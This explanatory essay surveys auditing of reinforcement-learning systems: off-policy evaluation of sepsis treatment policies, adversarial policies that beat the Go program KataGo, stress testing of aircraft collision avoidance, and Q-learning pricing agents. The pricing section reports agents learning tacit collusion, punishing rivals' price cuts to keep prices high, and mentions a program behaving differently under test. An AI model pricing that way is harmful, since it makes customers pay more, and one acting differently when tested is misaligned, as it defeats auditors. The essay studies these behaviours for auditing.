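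Rarely chosen actions can distort the learning as well as the evaluation. Gottesman and colleagues found that their policy recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm favoured an alternative that doctors had hardly tried. Komorowski and colleagues tried to prevent this by excluding rare transitions. They report that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, which leaves 237 where the figure was 5% or less. Even 5% is low for evaluation, because a patient whose treatment matches the recommendation at two steps where doctors chose it 5% of the time already has a weight of about 400.

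### Time steps, states and rewards

Vasopressors act almost at once, so a patient's blood pressure can change a lot within four hours. Suppose the average pressure in four successive hours is 50, 72, 75 and 75 mmHg, because a doctor gave a vasopressor after the first hour. The average over the whole period is 68, above the usual target of 65. Jeter and colleagues point out that a system given only such summaries could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues concede that four hours is "quite coarse" and describe it as an initial compromise with the available data.

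The learned policy also depends heavily on how researchers define the states. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same patient data into 100 states by k-means five times, changing only the random starting points, and trained a policy on each result. The later policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%, so a doctor would have little reason to trust any of these policies.

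Komorowski and colleagues built 500 models to vary the states, and picked the one with the best lower confidence bound on the Boston test patients. Choosing the best of 500 noisy estimates tends to exaggerate its value, though the test on the other 128 units should remove that bias. They also kept the chosen policy fixed and changed the model of the doctors' behaviour 500 times. The policy's lower bound was above the doctors' upper bound in 66.4% of these runs, so the conclusion depended on the choice of behaviour model.

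A reward that arrives only at the end makes it hard to tell which of a dozen decisions helped. Jeter and colleagues wanted intermediate rewards, such as one for restoring blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues reply that treatments that improve such measures have sometimes worsened survival in trials, so an agent rewarded for improving them could learn to do harm. Both concerns are reasonable, and researchers are still looking for a good compromise. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes clinically meaningful outcomes as sparse, delayed and hard to specify, and uses clinical notes to derive a better objective.

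Some of the criticism of the AI Clinician was weaker. Jeter and colleagues trained their own version on 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, and showed it leaving one patient's low blood pressure untreated for hours. Their model used one-hour steps and sicker patients, so this is weak evidence of what the original would have done. They also calculated an implausible sepsis rate of 83.5% for the 128-unit database, whereas Komorowski and colleagues got about 10% by including some 900,000 patients with no sign of infection. There was little disagreement on the main practical question, whether the system was ready for clinical use. Its developers wrote that it was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly and needed prospective testing.

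### Vasopressin timing: a learned rule and a trial

The most prominent recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), addresses a narrower question. Patients in septic shock usually receive norepinephrine first, and doctors may then add a second vasopressor, vasopressin. In this *JAMA* study, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to decide when to add it. They trained the rule on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 others. The study avoided several of the earlier problems by using one-hour steps, only two actions, and a reward that combined survival with blood pressure and other measurements.

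The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the external patients, compared with 31% in practice, and at a lower median norepinephrine dose (0.20 instead of 0.37 µg/kg/min). The rule scored better than actual practice under weighted importance sampling. In a separate analysis, the odds of death were 19% lower when doctors' decisions agreed with the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 40% of patients died when decisions differed from the rule, this odds ratio would mean that about 35% died when they agreed.

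Among their checks for confounding, Kalimouttou and colleagues tested whether the rule "predicted" something it couldn't affect, namely whether death fell in an odd- or even-numbered time block. Such a check can reveal some kinds of bias, but passing it doesn't rule out others. The data didn't include the source of infection or how quickly doctors brought it under control, and both could influence treatment and survival. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide to reading medical AI studies, urges caution because the benefit exceeds what randomised trials of similar drugs have found (relative risk 0.95, 95% interval 0.87 to 1.04). The 40% example gives a relative risk of 0.88, which is optimistic but just inside that interval. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said that OVISS does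 not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

VASSPR, a randomised trial whose results came out in October 2026, tested the simpler idea of starting vasopressin sooner. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated between adding vasopressin when the other vasopressors reached 0.1 µg/kg/min and adding it when they reached 0.4 µg/kg/min, according to the *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial*. The recommendation depended on the hospital's current strategy, not on a doctor's impression of the patient. Among the 3,959 patients, 28-day mortality was 31.8% with the lower threshold and 33.0% with the higher one, as HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) reports.

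VASSPR didn't test the OVISS rule, which adapts to each patient, but it produced a similar change in average practice. Vasopressin started after a median peak dose of 0.14 instead of 0.34 µg/kg/min of other vasopressors. If most of the OVISS benefit came from starting sooner, VASSPR should have shown more benefit. A modest effect is still possible, because even if the analysis included all 3,959 patients in two equal groups, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3 percentage points. Doctors also didn't always follow the strategy. Among the patients most likely to be affected by it, 68% received vasopressin under the lower threshold and 43% under the higher one.

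### An audit sequence

An auditor can start with checks that need only existing records, and go on to patients only if the policy passes them.

The auditor should first check how far the policy overlaps with practice. For each state, the auditor counts how often doctors chose the recommended action, then reports the effective sample size and describes the patients who receive most of the weight. An estimate that depends on 25 short-stay patients fails this check, whatever its value. Gottesman and colleagues recommend limiting policies to treatments that doctors have used often enough. They also suggest letting a policy offer several acceptable doses, so that more patients' treatment matches it.

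Next, the auditor should compare several estimators. A model-based estimator simulates virtual patients from the recorded transitions. Komorowski and colleagues' simulation reproduced the doctors' mortality, 22.47% against 22.5%, but this only confirms that the model fits the treatments doctors chose. Gottesman and colleagues' model predicted a return of about 70 for their learned policy, although saving every patient would have scored only about 50 at the usual length of stay. A *doubly robust* estimator, which combines a model with importance sampling, favoured the learned policy by a smaller margin. Weighted importance sampling without a model showed no clear advantage. The auditor should also test each estimator on some deliberately bad policies. An estimator that rates giving no treatment above the doctors' care shouldn't be used to judge the new policy.

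Clinicians should then review cases where the policy's treatment differs from the doctors'. There may be thousands, so it makes sense to start with those that most influence the result. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes an earlier proposal to find the moments with a high weight in the evaluation. Ideally, the reviewers wouldn't know which dose came from the policy. They can catch an untreated drop in blood pressure, but they may reject a better treatment because it is unfamiliar, so their approval is more a check on safety than a measure of benefit.

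A policy that passes can run silently, receiving live data and making recommendations that the treating staff don't see. This tests for problems that a tidy historical dataset hides, such as delayed laboratory results. In the original AI Clinician study, some results were available to the system before doctors could have seen them, although shifting them by four hours hardly changed the estimate. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* describes a planned study of this kind in four intensive care units, to check whether the software worked reliably in real time. In another experiment, XP1, researchers showed batches of patient data to off-duty doctors, according to registry text published by Syfrah. Neither design can show that patients do better, because the treating doctors continue as usual.

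The next step is to show the recommendations to the doctors in charge. A follow-up, XP2, planned to do this at the bedside with 64 patients, in preparation for a large randomised trial, according to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*. Registry data that AI Analytics retrieved in June 2026 listed the study's status as "unknown", with no update since February 2023, so we can't tell from the entry whether it took place. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), which used a model based on the AI Clinician, notes that recommendations only have an effect if somebody acts on them, so doctors' reactions need to be studied in their own right.

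Only a randomised trial can then measure the effect on survival without assuming that the records contain every confounder. Randomising whole hospitals or time periods, as VASSPR did, keeps doctors from applying what they learn from the policy to patients in the comparison group. The trial would need about 8,500 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33% to 31%, or about 1,300 per group for a fall from 33% to 28%. Allowing for the similarity of patients within a hospital would raise both numbers. The developers should not change the policy during the trial.

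## Superhuman Go programs beaten by a trained adversary

Programs that play the board game Go are easier to test than a sepsis policy, because anyone can run them through thousands of complete games and count the wins, while each patient's record shows only the treatment that patient received. Even top professionals can't normally beat KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. But in 2022, researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, although a human novice could beat that opponent.

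### How KataGo learns from its own games

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 × 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo's neural network has two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head estimates the chance of winning from the current position. Before each move, KataGo runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which tries possible continuations and explores the promising ones further. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move.

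KataGo learns by *self-play*:

1. The current network plays a game against itself, using search to choose the moves.
2. Training adjusts the policy head to predict the moves that the search preferred.
3. Training adjusts the value head to predict who won.
4. The improved network plays the next games.

The version that Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* had learned from about 57 million games. They estimate that it plays like a weak professional without search and is superhuman when its search uses more than 128 visits.

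In self-play, KataGo mostly learns about positions that its own style of play produces. Games against strong opponents rarely reach other positions, because strong players also avoid moves that look bad. A winning record against them is good evidence that KataGo plays well in positions that sensible play produces, but weak evidence that it plays well in others. One rare kind of position contains a *cyclic group*, a group of stones that loops around and connects to itself.

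Self-play can leave such weaknesses in place because training is finite and the two players share blind spots. If neither copy knows how to attack a cyclic group, neither has much reason to learn how to defend one. It was still reasonable to expect self-play to remove these weaknesses, because both players are trying to win, which should expose any easy exploit, and idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

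### Training against a frozen copy

An *adversarial policy* is a policy trained to make a particular opponent, called the victim, play badly. Wang and colleagues had grey-box access to their victim, KataGo, meaning they could feed any position into its network and read the output. During games, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The researchers adapted KataGo's training method in two ways. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's policy head to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary began with a random network that would have lost every game to the full-strength program, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weak version and switched to a stronger one each time it won often enough.

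The first adversary needed 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When KataGo played without search, the adversary won 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, this adversary lost every game.

They repeated the attack on the patched program and got a second adversary with a different strategy. It took 14% of KataGo's training compute and also beat the unpatched program:

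| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from 50 games, so its 95% interval is about 58% to 84%. More search clearly helps KataGo, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

### How the trap works

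The adversary first builds a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones, which the adversary slowly encircles and captures. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Until move 189 of one game that an expert analysed, KataGo could still have saved the ring with moves that any human at its level would have found easily.

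Search fails when the capture is too many moves away for KataGo's search to detect in time. In a sample of games the adversary won against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 moves in games where KataGo searched less. The researchers also took five positions from games KataGo had lost with 1 million visits and let it search them with 1 billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

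The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and over more than 2,300 games on a public Go server it reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Its search treated its human opponents as if they were KataGo, which handicapped it in these games. Still, KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and beginners can beat the adversary, so a single scale of playing strength can't describe these results.

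Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the server, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other people later used the strategy against several other top programs. KataGo had been public since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

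### From one game in a million to nearly every game

Suppose ordinary opponents create a certain trap once in a million games, and the program falls into it 99% of the time. The program loses to the trap in about one game in a million. A test of 10,000 ordinary games has only a 1% chance of including such a loss, and a 95% chance would require about 3 million games. But an adversary that can set up the trap in 98% of its games will win at least 97% of them against the same program ($0.98 \times 0.99$).

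This is the difference between average-case and worst-case evidence. Let $W(\pi, \sigma)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ beats opponent $\sigma$, and let $\mathcal{O}$ be the distribution of ordinary opponents. The two quantities are

$$\text{average case} = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma \sim \mathcal{O}}[W(\pi, \sigma)], \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_{\sigma} W(\pi, \sigma)$$

We can estimate a program's average win rate from a random sample of games. We can't calculate its worst-case win rate in Go, because there are too many possible opponents, but every adversary we find puts an upper limit on it. At 4,096 visits, KataGo's worst-case win rate is at most about 2.7%. A perfect player who took each colour equally often would win at least half its games against any opponent.

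Average performance is the right measure for a hobbyist who uses KataGo to review ordinary games. Worst-case performance matters more in a tournament with prize money, where opponents can study the program beforehand.

### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to fix the weakness. They judged each defence by training a new adversary against the defended program, because beating the old adversary shows only that the program can resist an attack it has already faced.

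KataGo's developer had already begun the first defence in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with cyclic groups. By May 2023, KataGo was beating the original adversary in 94.1% of games even without search, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. With search, KataGo stopped losing to that adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary further, using 8% as much compute as the defence had used, its win rate rose from 0% to 92%.

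*Beyond the Board* (2024) also describes a "gift attack" that doesn't use cyclic groups. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then tries to recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position prevents this. The adversary can then rescue a group that had seemed dead. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

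The second defence had nine rounds. In each, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the final adversary beat it in up to 90% of games, using 26% as much training compute. A separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the compute. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence made some attacks harder.

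The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might make large rings hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program from scratch with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program reached top human level but had the same weakness.

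| Defence | Earlier adversary's win rate | New adversary's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions | 0% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Low single digits | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% |

The transformer's 2.5% comes from games with only 512 visits. More search normally helps the victim, so the comparison probably understates how much the new training helped the adversary.

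Most of the new attacks were variants of the cyclic attack, differing in details such as the size of the ring or the stones inside it. People find them all about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program may not explore enough when its opponent plays the same way it does, but their experiments don't rule out a more general problem with neural networks. They suggest training against many more attacks or against a varied population of opponents. Training against many more attacks would take a lot of compute with current methods, since finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them in the nine-round experiment.

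Later work treats the problem as open. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists the KataGo attacks among the known imperfections of Go programs. It cites the earlier experiments and reports no new attack, so it doesn't establish whether the newest networks are still vulnerable. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less computation and searches for situations an agent handles badly without first training an adversary.

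### Searching for the likeliest accident

A similar search can help test aircraft software, even though pilots don't try to collide, because random simulation rarely produces the dangerous cases. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied such a search to prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to replace TCAS, the existing collision-avoidance system on large aircraft. Both systems track nearby aircraft and tell pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision.

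In *adaptive stress testing*, a reinforcement learning agent controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as gusts of wind or, in this study, how the pilots fly when they have no instruction to follow. Its aim is to cause a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A search that only looked for failures could find many absurd ones, since almost any system fails if another vehicle swerves into its path at the last moment. The reward therefore also favours likely events:

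$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a near-collision} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at each earlier step} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ is the distance between the aircraft at their closest. The last line is the log-probability (strictly, log-density) of the disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so among routes to a near-collision, the agent gets the most reward from the most likely one. For example, a route whose three steps have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 has a total probability of 0.025 and a log score of −3.7. A route with three steps of 0.2 has a total probability of 0.008 and a log score of −4.8, so the first route gives more reward.

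The method doesn't need access to the internals of the software or the simulator. As *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes, the agent can choose the seeds for the simulator's random number generators, which determine everything that happens by chance. Anyone with the same simulator can then replay a failure from its list of seeds.

Lee and colleagues searched 100 starting situations with two aircraft and 100 with three, and found near-collisions in 18 and 25 of them respectively. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation found none in the same computing time. The researchers chose starting situations that were likely to lead to conflict, and the agent then steered towards a collision, so these figures are not accident rates. Many of the failures needed a very unlikely combination of sharp turns, fast climbs and bad timing.

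Some findings were more useful to the developers. In one three-aircraft case, the system told all three pilots to follow the same climb rate, so the aircraft got closer without gaining vertical separation. This happened because the system coordinates aircraft in pairs. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

The researchers also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side, rewarding the agent for encounters in which only one of them failed. For each system's failures, they searched 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten best routes from each situation. They found 28 routes on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS failed. ACAS X is safer on average, having reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54% in much larger sets of ordinary simulations. But its later alerts, which avoid many unnecessary warnings, sometimes leave too little time when aircraft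 are climbing or descending fast.

### What a search can prove

One lost game proves that KataGo can lose in that way, and anyone can replay the moves to check. A near-collision in a simulator is equally good proof about the simulated system, but its relevance to real flights depends on how closely the simulator matches them. Lee and colleagues' model left out the early traffic alerts that warn pilots of nearby aircraft, so it probably overstated the risk of sudden manoeuvres. Any safety argument based on simulator tests has this limitation.

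A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. In the 82 two-aircraft situations where the search found no near-collision, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether none was possible or the search had missed it. The arms race in Go included clear misses. In rounds five, six and eight, the new adversary did poorly against the KataGo version it was attacking, which made those versions look robust, but the final adversary later beat all of them. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

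If a program has no failures in 10,000 randomly sampled games, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate in games of that kind is below about 0.03%. An adversarial search that finds no flaw gives no such limit, because it doesn't sample games at random and we don't know how likely it was to find an existing flaw. An auditor therefore needs both kinds of test if the system may face someone who wants it to fail.

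Mathematical proof can rule out failures, but usually only for a small or simplified system. In Go, specialised solvers can prove whether a particular group of stones will survive by working through the relevant replies, but this is far from a proof about whole games. Lee and colleagues note that exhaustive methods are also hard to apply to large aviation systems, so analysts often simplify the model or check only part of it.

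When proof isn't possible, an auditor who reports a failed search should at least state the method, access and computing budget. The auditor can also test the search on an older version of the system with a known flaw. If the search can't find the cyclic weakness in the 2022 version of KataGo, its failure to find anything in a newer version is very weak evidence of safety.

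## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Go players have a reason to exploit each other's weaknesses because one player's gain is the other's loss. But two shops selling similar goods can both gain by not undercutting each other, which leaves their customers paying more. Economists call it *collusion* when firms keep prices high by rewarding restraint and punishing price cuts, and *tacit* collusion when they do this without communicating.

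Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, asked whether pricing software could learn tacit collusion by itself. They cite a study of best-selling Amazon items in which more than a third of sellers had automated their pricing by 2015. A seller's own tests are unlikely to reveal collusion, because higher profit counts as success and a trial against a rival with fixed prices leaves out the reactions that sustain collusion.

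### Two sellers that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues simulated two sellers of similar products, each with a program that set its prices. In each period, both programs simultaneously picked one of 15 prices, and customers bought one product, the other or neither. Each program received data on its own profit and both sellers' last prices. The programs had no way to exchange messages, no information about demand and no instruction to cooperate.

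Both programs used *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for every state $s$ and action $a$, which estimates the total discounted profit from charging price $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well afterwards. Here the state is the pair of last prices, so there are 225 states and 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updates the one entry it has just used:

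$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the profit just earned, $s'$ is the new state, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose an entry is 100, the profit is 8, and the best entry in the new state is 104. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\alpha = 0.15$, the bracket equals 106.8 and the entry rises to about 101.

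A program that always chose the price with the highest entry might never try better ones. So the program picks a price at random with a probability that starts at 100% and declines over time. In the main experiment, this probability was 67% after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million.

The researchers compared profits with two benchmarks. At the competitive price, neither seller could earn more in the current period by changing its own price. The monopoly price gives the two sellers the highest combined profit. With a unit cost of 1, these prices were about 1.47 and 1.9. If $\bar{r}$ is a seller's average profit after learning, $r_C$ its competitive profit and $r_M$ its monopoly profit, the *profit gain* is

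$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{r} - r_C}{r_M - r_C}$$

For example, a seller that would earn 10 under competition and 20 under monopoly has a profit gain of 85% if it earns 18.5.

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration rates. The average profit gain was between 70% and 90%, and 85% in the main experiment. Prices were nearly always above the competitive level but rarely as high as the monopoly price. The gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. In early laboratory experiments, human sellers rarely colluded in groups of three and almost never in groups of four, though later results are more mixed.

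### What happened after a price cut

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to find a better price. To check, the researchers forced one seller in each trained pair to cut its price for a single period, then let both programs continue as before.

The rival cut its price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. From a starting price of 1.78, for instance, the rival lowered its price to about 1.54 whatever the size of the forced cut. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

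A made-up example shows why the punishment works. Two sellers each earn 10 per period at the high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 15 at once, then 6, 8 and 9 during the price war, and 10 again once prices recover. That adds up to 48 over five periods, compared with 50 if it had kept the high price.

Calvano and colleagues also tested the programs without the conditions that make punishment possible. When they cut the discount factor to 0.35, so later profits counted for little, the gain fell to 16%. Programs with no memory of past prices also made only modest gains. Rounding the competitive price up to the next permitted price could alone produce a gain of 12%, so these programs were pricing almost competitively. These results are evidence that Q-learning does not always overprice in this market.

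### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where stations have had to report price changes immediately since 2013 and pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that in areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted such software. A station's margin is the difference between its retail price and the wholesale price. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in a draft of the same paper, gave these results:

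| Local market | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | +38%, or 3.2 cents per litre |

The estimate for two adopters has changed between versions. A 2020 working paper by Assad put it at 28%. Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, give almost 40% for markets with two or three stations, all of which adopted.

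Stations don't announce when they adopt pricing software, so the researchers had to infer it from how stations set prices. For the draft, they measured how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how fast it reacted to rivals. They found the week in which each measure shifted most sharply, called a break, and counted a station as an adopter if at least two breaks fell within four weeks of each other. This identified about 30% of stations. The later version used four measures, including reactions to oil prices and weather, and identified about 20%. Most of the breaks came in mid-2017, as expected if they reflect the new software.

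Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from others in ways that also affect margins. For example, a new manager might buy the software and raise prices for unrelated reasons. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a brand's head office can subsidise the software. This helps only if the brand affects margins through the software alone. If a head office introduced the software and a new pricing policy together, the estimated effect of the software would include the effect of the policy.

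In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms, which would fit a slow learning process. Stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cuts immediately, but not its price rises. This result may partly reflect how the researchers identified adopters, because fast reaction to rivals was one of the signs they used. That doesn't obviously explain why only the response to cuts changed.

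The study also can't show whether rival stations used separate programs. Harrington (2024) notes that software from one company, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany. If two neighbouring stations bought the same product, the higher margins might come from its design or from pooled data. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to survey which stations use which software. They know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies involved.

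### Slow learning

In one typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle down, which would take about eight years at one price change every five minutes. A petrol station that changed its price every ten minutes would make only about 53,000 changes in a year, so either the German software learns much more efficiently than these programs did, or the delay in the margins has another cause.

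Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise well before learning ends, and that firms could train their software in simulation first. They tested how well such training carries over by pairing each trained program with a rival it had not trained against. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what a program had learned worked only against its original rival. But the new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the time the original pairs took, at a profit gain somewhat below 85%.

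Recent papers have also looked for ways around the delay. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) calls live Q-learning impractical in real markets and uses a program trained beforehand, which punishes price cuts and then returns to cooperating. A firm could also write such a rule by hand. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tested more advanced learning algorithms in the same simple market. In some runs, they reached collusive prices much faster than Q-learning, and each seller's strategy was a best response to the other's. This did not happen in other runs.

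Sellers built on language models might not need this training, because they already have general knowledge of markets and pricing. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) examines markets in which different language models compete, which is one case of the broader question of how language model agents coordinate.

### Simple markets

*Who Leads and Who Collects* points out that most studies of algorithmic collusion involve only two firms. Theory predicts that collusion is harder with more firms. Real markets also change. When Calvano and colleagues let one seller enter and leave at random, the profit gain fell below 60%, punishments became mild, and undercutting was often profitable.

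*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that random variation in when sellers update their prices can reduce collusion. It concludes that concern may be exaggerated where programs can't easily see a rival's current price. This offers little reassurance about German petrol stations, because the reporting rules make every price visible.

Learned prices can fall below the competitive level when sellers also make decisions about advertising. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) reports this result in some market conditions when sellers bid for advertising as well as set prices. A regulator therefore can't assume that learning software raises prices in every market. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025), which reviews the two-seller experiments, also lists several in which collusion was fragile.

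### Collusion or poor exploration?

A seller can overprice by mistake. Suppose it tries €5 only while its rival is running a sale, records a poor profit and never tries €5 again. After the sale, €5 might be its best price, but its table still shows a higher value for €6. If both sellers make this mistake, their prices stay high although neither would punish the other for cutting its price.

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, cite two papers that take this view. Abada and Lambin showed that imperfect exploration can make prices look collusive. Den Boer and colleagues examined the Q-learning experiments in detail and judged the evidence too weak to show that Q-learning programs systematically learn collusive strategies.

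In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues respond to a related argument by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes. Calvano and colleagues attribute the difference to how the programs explore, and say that programs that explore at random do learn genuine collusion. The forced price cuts in the original experiment are strong evidence for this, but in only about half of the pairs had the sellers reached a point where neither could gain by changing its strategy. The other pairs were close, and the average loss from not choosing the best strategy was about 0.2%.

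A customer who pays €6 instead of €5 is equally worse off whatever the cause, but the cause affects how long high prices are likely to last. If a rival's price is high by mistake, a better program could profit by undercutting it, but if rivals punish price cuts, undercutting would be unprofitable.

### Calibrated regret

Calvano and colleagues suggest that an authority could obtain a seller's program and run it in a simulated market. Clark and Ershov propose doing this before the program goes into use, to see whether it punishes price cuts. Hartline and colleagues point out that simulated conditions may differ from real ones, and that a program could behave differently under test, as Volkswagen's cars did. Judging by the experiment with new partners, a program tested without its usual rival may also look almost competitive at first.

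Hartline and colleagues would instead test data that the seller logs during normal use. Their standard is that a seller isn't colluding if its prices are close to the best response to the market it faces. They measure the distance from this standard by *calibrated regret*, the average extra profit the seller would have made by consistently replacing one price with another:

$$\max_{\sigma}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[(\sigma(p_t) - c)\,x_t(\sigma(p_t)) - (p_t - c)\,x_t(p_t)\Big]$$

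Here $p_t$ is the price in round $t$, $c$ is the cost per item, and $x_t(p)$ is how much the seller would have sold at price $p$, given its rivals' actual prices. The replacement rule $\sigma$ assigns a substitute to each price, for example €5 whenever the seller charged €6.

Suppose a shop sells phone cases that cost it €2 each. Half its days are busy and half are quiet, and it can tell which is which. It charges €6 on busy days and €4 on quiet ones.

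| | Profit at €4 | Profit at €5 | Profit at €6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy day (charged €6) | €20 (10 sold) | €27 (9 sold) | €24 (6 sold) |
| Quiet day (charged €4) | €12 (6 sold) | €6 (2 sold) | €0 (none sold) |

The shop earns an average of €18 a day. Charging €5 instead of €6 would add €3 on each busy day, while replacing the €4 price with any other would not raise earnings. Since half the days are busy, the calibrated regret is €1.50 a day.

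A simpler test would compare the shop's earnings with those from the best single price. The shop does well on this test, because charging €5 every day would have earned an average of only €16.50. But its gain from telling the days apart is large enough to hide the overpricing on busy days. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) found another weakness in this test. Even when sellers have no special information, one seller can lead another into high prices for long periods while both pass.

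Calibrated regret holds rivals' prices fixed at their actual values in each round, so a seller can't justify a high price by saying that a cut would have started a price war. Correlated prices are allowed, since higher weekday demand may lead two hotels to charge more on the same days.

The audit also doesn't need to determine whether a high price comes from punishment or poor exploration, because either can produce regret. The drawback is that a seller that is merely bad at pricing fails too. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable because sellers could use known algorithms whose average calibrated regret approaches zero however their rivals behave.

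### Unknown costs

The calculation needs the shop's cost per case, which the regulator may not know. If the true cost were €3, the shop would earn €18 on busy days at either €5 or €6, and €4 would still be its best price on quiet days. Its regret would then be zero, even though its prices and sales were the same.

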